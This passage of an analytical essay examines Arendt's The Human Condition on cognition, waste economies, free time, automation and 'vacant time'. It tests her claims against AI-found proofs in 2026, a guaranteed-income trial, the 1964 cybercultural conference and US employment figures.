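The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a hard test for this passage. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results by one of its models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, as writing that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a new way of encoding information so that it can be tested. Checking a finished proof line by line is logical reasoning in Arendt's sense, but finding this one took more than fast calculation, because no rule specified which code to construct. Unlike multiplication, the search could also fail. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried the model on about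 4,000 problems and it solved roughly a tenth of them, with about three hours of heavy computing for each. Arendt calls this kind of search, which has a definite aim, may fail and ends with a result, cognition. She could insist that a proof is only a long chain of conclusions, but then the mathematicians who spent years looking for it were only reckoning too. She can keep her distinction if she accepts that machines are capable of cognition as well as reasoning, but then she must give up her claim that they surpass us only in speed. The proofs don't affect her account of thought, since giving a machine problems to solve cannot show whether it thinks.

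Arendt's prologue fits these events better. In it she fears that people may become unable to think and speak about the things they are able to do, and would then "need artificial machines to do our thinking and speaking" (p. 3). Aaronson reported that when OpenAI released the results, hardly any human understood the proofs, and Moshkovitz could not read hers without help from AI. But she and several colleagues studied it closely, again with an AI model, and by the end of the month she was explaining it to others at a whiteboard. So in this case, at least, people had knowledge without understanding for a few weeks, and they came to understand the proof because they cared to.

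### Who still makes, acts and thinks?

Arendt qualifies her claim on the last pages of the book, calling it only "quite conceivable" that the modern age, which began with an outburst of activity, will end in passivity (p. 322).

Making survives mainly among artists. Only scientists still act, "at least in the sense of the releasing of processes" (p. 323). Arendt finds it ironic that people long considered so impractical are the ones who still know how to act together. The scientific societies of the seventeenth century had their own moral standards and code of honor, and they grew into one of the most powerful groups in history. But scientists act upon nature and not among other people, so their action lacks the meaning that comes from revealing who they are and leaving stories behind (p. 324).

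"Exclusive" is too strong, even by her own standards. As Canovan recounts, the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 broke out while Arendt was working on the book, and she followed its citizens' councils with enthusiasm. She could reply that such uprisings are rare, and that Hungary was hardly a society of contented consumers. But that reply would not cover the American demonstrations against the Vietnam War, which she also welcomed, because many of the demonstrators had grown up in the society she describes.

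Arendt is most hopeful about thought. People can still think wherever they are politically free, and although thinkers were probably always few, she sees no reason to believe they have become fewer. But she considers thought more vulnerable than any other capacity, and says it is far easier to act than to think under tyranny (p. 324). She also suspects that thinking would surpass every other activity if sheer activity were the only measure, and she ends the book with Cato's remark that a man is never more active than when he does nothing (p. 325).

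## Would abundance and automation free a society of consumers?

Marx and the labor movements hoped that machines would one day meet people's needs in a few hours and leave the rest of the day for better things. Arendt expected a society of laborers to spend that free time consuming more, and she thought its economy depended on this consumption.

### Why abundance requires waste

People can pool their labor. When one laborer tires or dies, another takes over, so a collective labor force never runs out. But each person has only one stomach and can sit on only one chair at a time. Arendt concludes that output can grow without limit while the capacity to consume stays tied to the individual (p. 124). A society that wants its wealth to keep growing must therefore get the same people to consume more. The simplest way is to have them use up and replace durable goods, such as chairs, as quickly as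 they do dresses.

Suppose a household owns four chairs and each lasts 40 years. On average it buys one every ten years, so a million such households buy 100,000 chairs a year. If each chair lasts only four years, every household buys one a year and the chair makers sell a million. Selling a million of the durable chairs each year would leave each household with 40 of them after 40 years. Sales depend on how long people keep their chairs, so a change of fashion that leads people to replace them after four years raises sales as much as poor construction does.

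Arendt therefore sees waste as something the economy depends on, not just a bad habit that thrift could cure. In what she calls a "waste economy", people must discard things almost as quickly as they appear, or the whole process will end suddenly and catastrophically (p. 134). If the million households went back to keeping their chairs for 40 years, nine out of ten chair makers would eventually have no work.

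But a society could respond to high productivity in other ways. It could make the 100,000 durable chairs and shorten the working day, or spend its growing income on services such as piano lessons and physiotherapy. In Arendt's terms people consume such services at once, so this would still be a consumers' society, but its chairs could remain durable. Her argument therefore applies to a society that insists on selling ever more *things*. She presents it cautiously, because mankind as a whole was still very far from the limit of abundance and she could see the solution only tentatively, in single countries (p. 124).

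### Where does free time go?

Arendt argues that shorter working hours would do little to free people who spend the extra time consuming. She thinks Marx's hope that free time would emancipate people rests on a mistaken picture of labor power as energy that can never be lost, so that whatever people don't spend on drudgery will automatically nourish "higher" activities (p. 133). In her view, the *animal laborans* spends his spare time only on consumption, and the more time he has, the greedier his appetites become. His tastes may become more refined, but this makes matters worse, because eventually no object is safe from being consumed. She is somewhat unfair to Marx here, since he called a shorter working day a requirement for freedom, not a guarantee of it.

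She contrasts modern free time with *skholē*, the leisure of ancient Greek citizens. *Skholē* was a deliberate abstention, rather than time saved from labor, and it covered everything connected with merely staying alive, including both labor and consumption. The citizens' frugality was a sign of it (pp. 131–132 n. 84). Someone who goes shopping after work has stopped laboring but is still consuming. The Greek citizens could abstain from labor because slaves did it for them. As Arendt reads him, Marx took the Athens of Pericles as his model, with productive labor in place of the slaves (p. 133).

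Arendt also thinks modern people have gained less free time than it seems. She cites an estimate that the Middle Ages had 141 official holidays a year, and argues that progress looks large only because people measure it against the terrible hours of early industry (p. 132 n. 85). If labor almost disappeared, she expects that people would need some other way to tire themselves out every day, or they would lose the capacity to consume (p. 131). Modern gyms, where office workers pay to exhaust themselves, fit this remark well.

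Arendt's "never" is false if taken literally, since some people spend their evenings serving on a town council or building a boat. She could reply that these people are not behaving as *animal laborans*, but then her statement would be true by definition and would not predict how people use their free time. It is more useful to test the weaker claim that people who gain free time will mostly use it to consume.

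*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on this question. It studied a program in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined, and their average household income was about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised it by roughly 40 percent. Participants used a phone app to record how they spent their time, in 15-minute steps, on one random weekday and one random weekend day each month.

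Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, and their rate of employment fell by 3.9 percentage points. They used the extra time largely for leisure, but this result is shaky because neither social nor solitary leisure rose significantly by itself, and leisure is the largest increase only when the two are combined. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but no significant number started one. They spent most of the money on consumption, above all on services and goods that don't last.

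Younger recipients may be an exception. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that they worked 1.8 fewer hours a week and were more likely to study. Arendt probably would not have considered this an escape from the laboring society, at least where people study to get a better job.

The trial supports Arendt's view that free time does not automatically lead to higher activities, but it gives much less support to her gloomier claim. The diaries' categories do not separate watching television with a friend from planning a protest with one, since both can count as social leisure. Poor families who buy more food and clothing are hardly showing greed. Above all, 1.4 hours a week is only 12 minutes a day, too little to take up a new way of life.

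According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI contributed $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants in the trial received, because its co-founder Sam Altman believes that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces people in jobs. In a dissertation on *The Human Condition*, Lewicki argues that anyone who proposes a basic income for this purpose must face Arendt's "problem of idleness", the likelihood that people freed from jobs will turn to consumption. A basic income would give them money and time, but on Arendt's view they would still lack something to do together.

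### From the hand tool to the automatic factory

Arendt distinguishes tools from machines by whether the user sets the pace. A hammer follows the hand, whereas even the most primitive machine guides the body's movements and eventually replaces them (p. 147). She then describes three stages of modern technology (pp. 148–149). In the first, steam engines and early machine tools imitated natural forces and the movements of the hand, but with more power. In the second, which began with electricity, people began setting off natural processes that would never have happened otherwise. Manufacturing, which had been a series of separate steps, became one continuous process, as on an assembly line. In the third stage, automation, machines also take over monitoring and control.

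Arendt uses "automatic" literally, to mean moving by itself. Automated production resembles the growth of a tree because, unlike in carpentry, it no longer makes sense to separate the operation from the product or to say that the operation exists for the product's sake (pp. 150–151). Such a system might supply mankind with necessities as reliably as nature once did and still destroy the lasting world that people built as a barrier against nature (p. 152). Arendt therefore finds the usual debate about whether machines serve or enslave us too narrow, and asks whether they still serve *the world and its things* (p. 151).

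Her main evidence is a change in how firms design products. John Diebold, an early American advocate of automation, advised firms to redesign their products to suit the machine. Arendt infers that products will keep certain "basic functions" but take their shape from what the machine can do, regardless of human standards of usefulness or beauty (p. 152). For instance, a furniture company may sell a one-piece plastic chair mainly because a molding machine can make one every minute.

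However, equipment has always influenced design. Pots are round because potters use wheels, and cloth is rectangular because weavers use looms, yet potters and weavers still cared about beauty. Computer-controlled machines can also make a single chair from a customer's drawing, so people can have more control over its shape than the assembly line gave them. Whether firms offer this depends on what they can sell, so Arendt's complaint is at least as much about the market as about machines.

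### Who would do the housework?

In the prologue, Arendt predicts that automation will probably "empty the factories" within a few decades and free mankind from the burden of labor (p. 4). She compares this to a fairy tale in which a wish comes true at the wrong moment. Earlier societies had at least a few people who knew what freedom from labor was for. A laboring society makes everyone equal as laborers, so it has no political or spiritual aristocracy that could revive other activities. She thinks nothing could be worse than the prospect of "a society of laborers without labor" (p. 5).

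But Arendt writes later in the book that a hundred kitchen gadgets and half a dozen robots in the cellar can never fully replace one servant (p. 122). In her view, a tool can do its part in making a thing and then stop, but living requires endless services that only another living being can provide.

Arendt appeals to Aristotle, who imagined shuttles that weave by themselves. According to her, he concluded that craftsmen would then need no assistants but households would still need slaves. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, quotes the same passage in connection with automation, and in his translation the self-moving instruments would allow masters to do without slaves too. Arendt seems to have merged this sentence with the lines after it, where Aristotle says that slaves serve living and not production, but the prediction that households would still need slaves is her own.

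If Arendt is right about servants, automation could replace factory workers and still leave a great deal of labor, such as feeding babies, washing the sick and cleaning up after dinner. Her prologue treats labor mostly as paid production, but her definition includes these chores, so a society of laborers without labor is further away than she suggests.

Arendt also worries that machines, even if they don't eliminate labor, make necessity easier to bear and therefore easier to forget. She argues that people can be free only if they know they are subject to necessity, because they win their freedom in trying to escape it (p. 121). Someone who has a tap instead of carrying water home every morning may not think about needing water until a pipe bursts. Her argument about forgetting is plausible, but the person with the tap also has the morning free, and Arendt herself thinks that people need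 free time in order to act.

### What does "vacant time" add?

In 1964 Arendt returned to automation in "On the Human Condition", a talk collected in *Thinking Without a Banister*. She gave it at a New York conference on the "cybercultural revolution" organized by Alice Mary Hilton, who expected computers to bring the biggest change since the Neolithic Revolution (Nerdinger, *Stop being Poor! Alice Mary Hilton and 1960ies Cyberculture*). Many speakers thought that most people would soon have no job, and some looked forward to a flowering of art and politics. Arendt offered them little comfort (Bassett, *Anti-computing*, 2021).

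She told the audience not to assume that "free" time would produce culture by itself. Even privileged groups who had never had to labor feared they would deteriorate in complete freedom. The Romans kept their idle population quiet with bread and circuses, while Greek citizens spent so much of the day on politics that they had no idle time.

Arendt's new argument in the talk is about adaptation. People adapt because their surroundings shape them, she said, and she herself had gone from horse-drawn carriages to credit cards in one lifetime. But empty time does not shape anyone; Bassett quotes her as saying, "Vacant time is nothingness." People who had adapted to everything else might therefore be unable to adapt to a life without labor.

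This is bleaker than *The Human Condition*, where consumption fills the spare hours. A passage from *Between Past and Future* (1961), reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, helps to connect the two. Arendt describes vacant time as what is left over after labor and sleep, a gap in the cycle of labor that entertainment is supposed to fill. If labor ends, there is no cycle for the gap to interrupt, and all waking life becomes left-over time.

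But her argument about adaptation conflicts with the book, where she says that everything people encounter, natural or man-made, immediately becomes a condition of their existence (p. 147). People with nothing to do still live in houses, among neighbors and, since the 1950s, usually in front of a screen. By her own principle, all of this shapes them. It may shape them badly, but that is a different objection from saying that nothing shapes them.

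Other speakers pointed to people who already lived without paid work. James Boggs, a Black auto worker and activist, said that African Americans would be the first to lose their jobs but were well prepared for it, since employers had long shut them out of work. Betty Friedan, the feminist writer, made a similar point about middle-class housewives. Arendt wanted to discuss the average American citizen and had little to say to either of them. Hilton remarked that people always seemed to think it was others who could not handle leisure.

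### How has the forecast fared?

The Spectator's review of the book (1958) suggested that Arendt's "eternity of passive boredom" might be far off. Arendt predicts both that machines will take over labor and that people without labor will have nothing worth doing, but either could come true without the other.

The first prediction has not come true on her timetable. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American factories employed about 15 million people in 1958, almost 20 million in 1979 and somewhat under 13 million in 2025. Total payroll employment roughly tripled over the period, from about 51 million to about 159 million. Factories now employ about one American worker in twelve, compared with more than one in four when the book came out. Some of these factory jobs were automated and some moved abroad, but most people who would once have worked in a factory found other jobs.

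Victor Perlo, a left-wing economist at the 1964 conference, came closer. Bassett recounts his argument that people's wants would grow with the capacity to produce, and that new kinds of jobs would follow. He gave astronauts and computer programmers as examples, and programmers did become very numerous, though astronauts remained few.

AI makes this record a less reliable guide to the future. People could move out of the factories because there was still work for them in offices, hospitals and laboratories. Arendt expected automation to release human brain power as well as labor power (p. 149 n. 12), and AI systems that prove theorems can compete for jobs that earlier machines could not do. If her first claim is now coming true, paid hours per adult should fall in offices as well as factories, and should stay low even when the economy is growing. A fall in factory jobs alone would be much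 weaker evidence, because factory jobs have declined since 1979 while people found work elsewhere.

Arendt was more cautious about the consumers' society than about the automation of factories. She called it more alarming as an ideal than as an existing reality (p. 133), and thought the shorter working week was still a long way from a life without labor (p. 132). If the ideal were fully realized, she added, people would no longer live in a world at all (p. 134). These claims fit poorly with her prologue's prediction that automation would probably empty the factories in a "few decades", and they have held up better than that prediction.

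The second claim is harder to test because people without jobs usually have other problems too. The unemployed are short of money and often ashamed, and many retired people are in poor health. A fair test would need healthy people with a secure income, plenty of time and no job to go back to. The result would support Arendt if they spent nearly all their time on entertainment and shopping, even where they had places to meet and public business to take part in. It would count against her if many of them started associations, made lasting things or helped to govern their towns.

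Friedan's housewives are an imperfect case of this kind because they had children and homes to look after. But many had a secure income and no paid job, and a good number complained of an emptiness much like the one Arendt described. In 1966, two years after the conference, Friedan and others founded the National Organization for Women. Many housewives joined the movement that followed, which was action in Arendt's sense.
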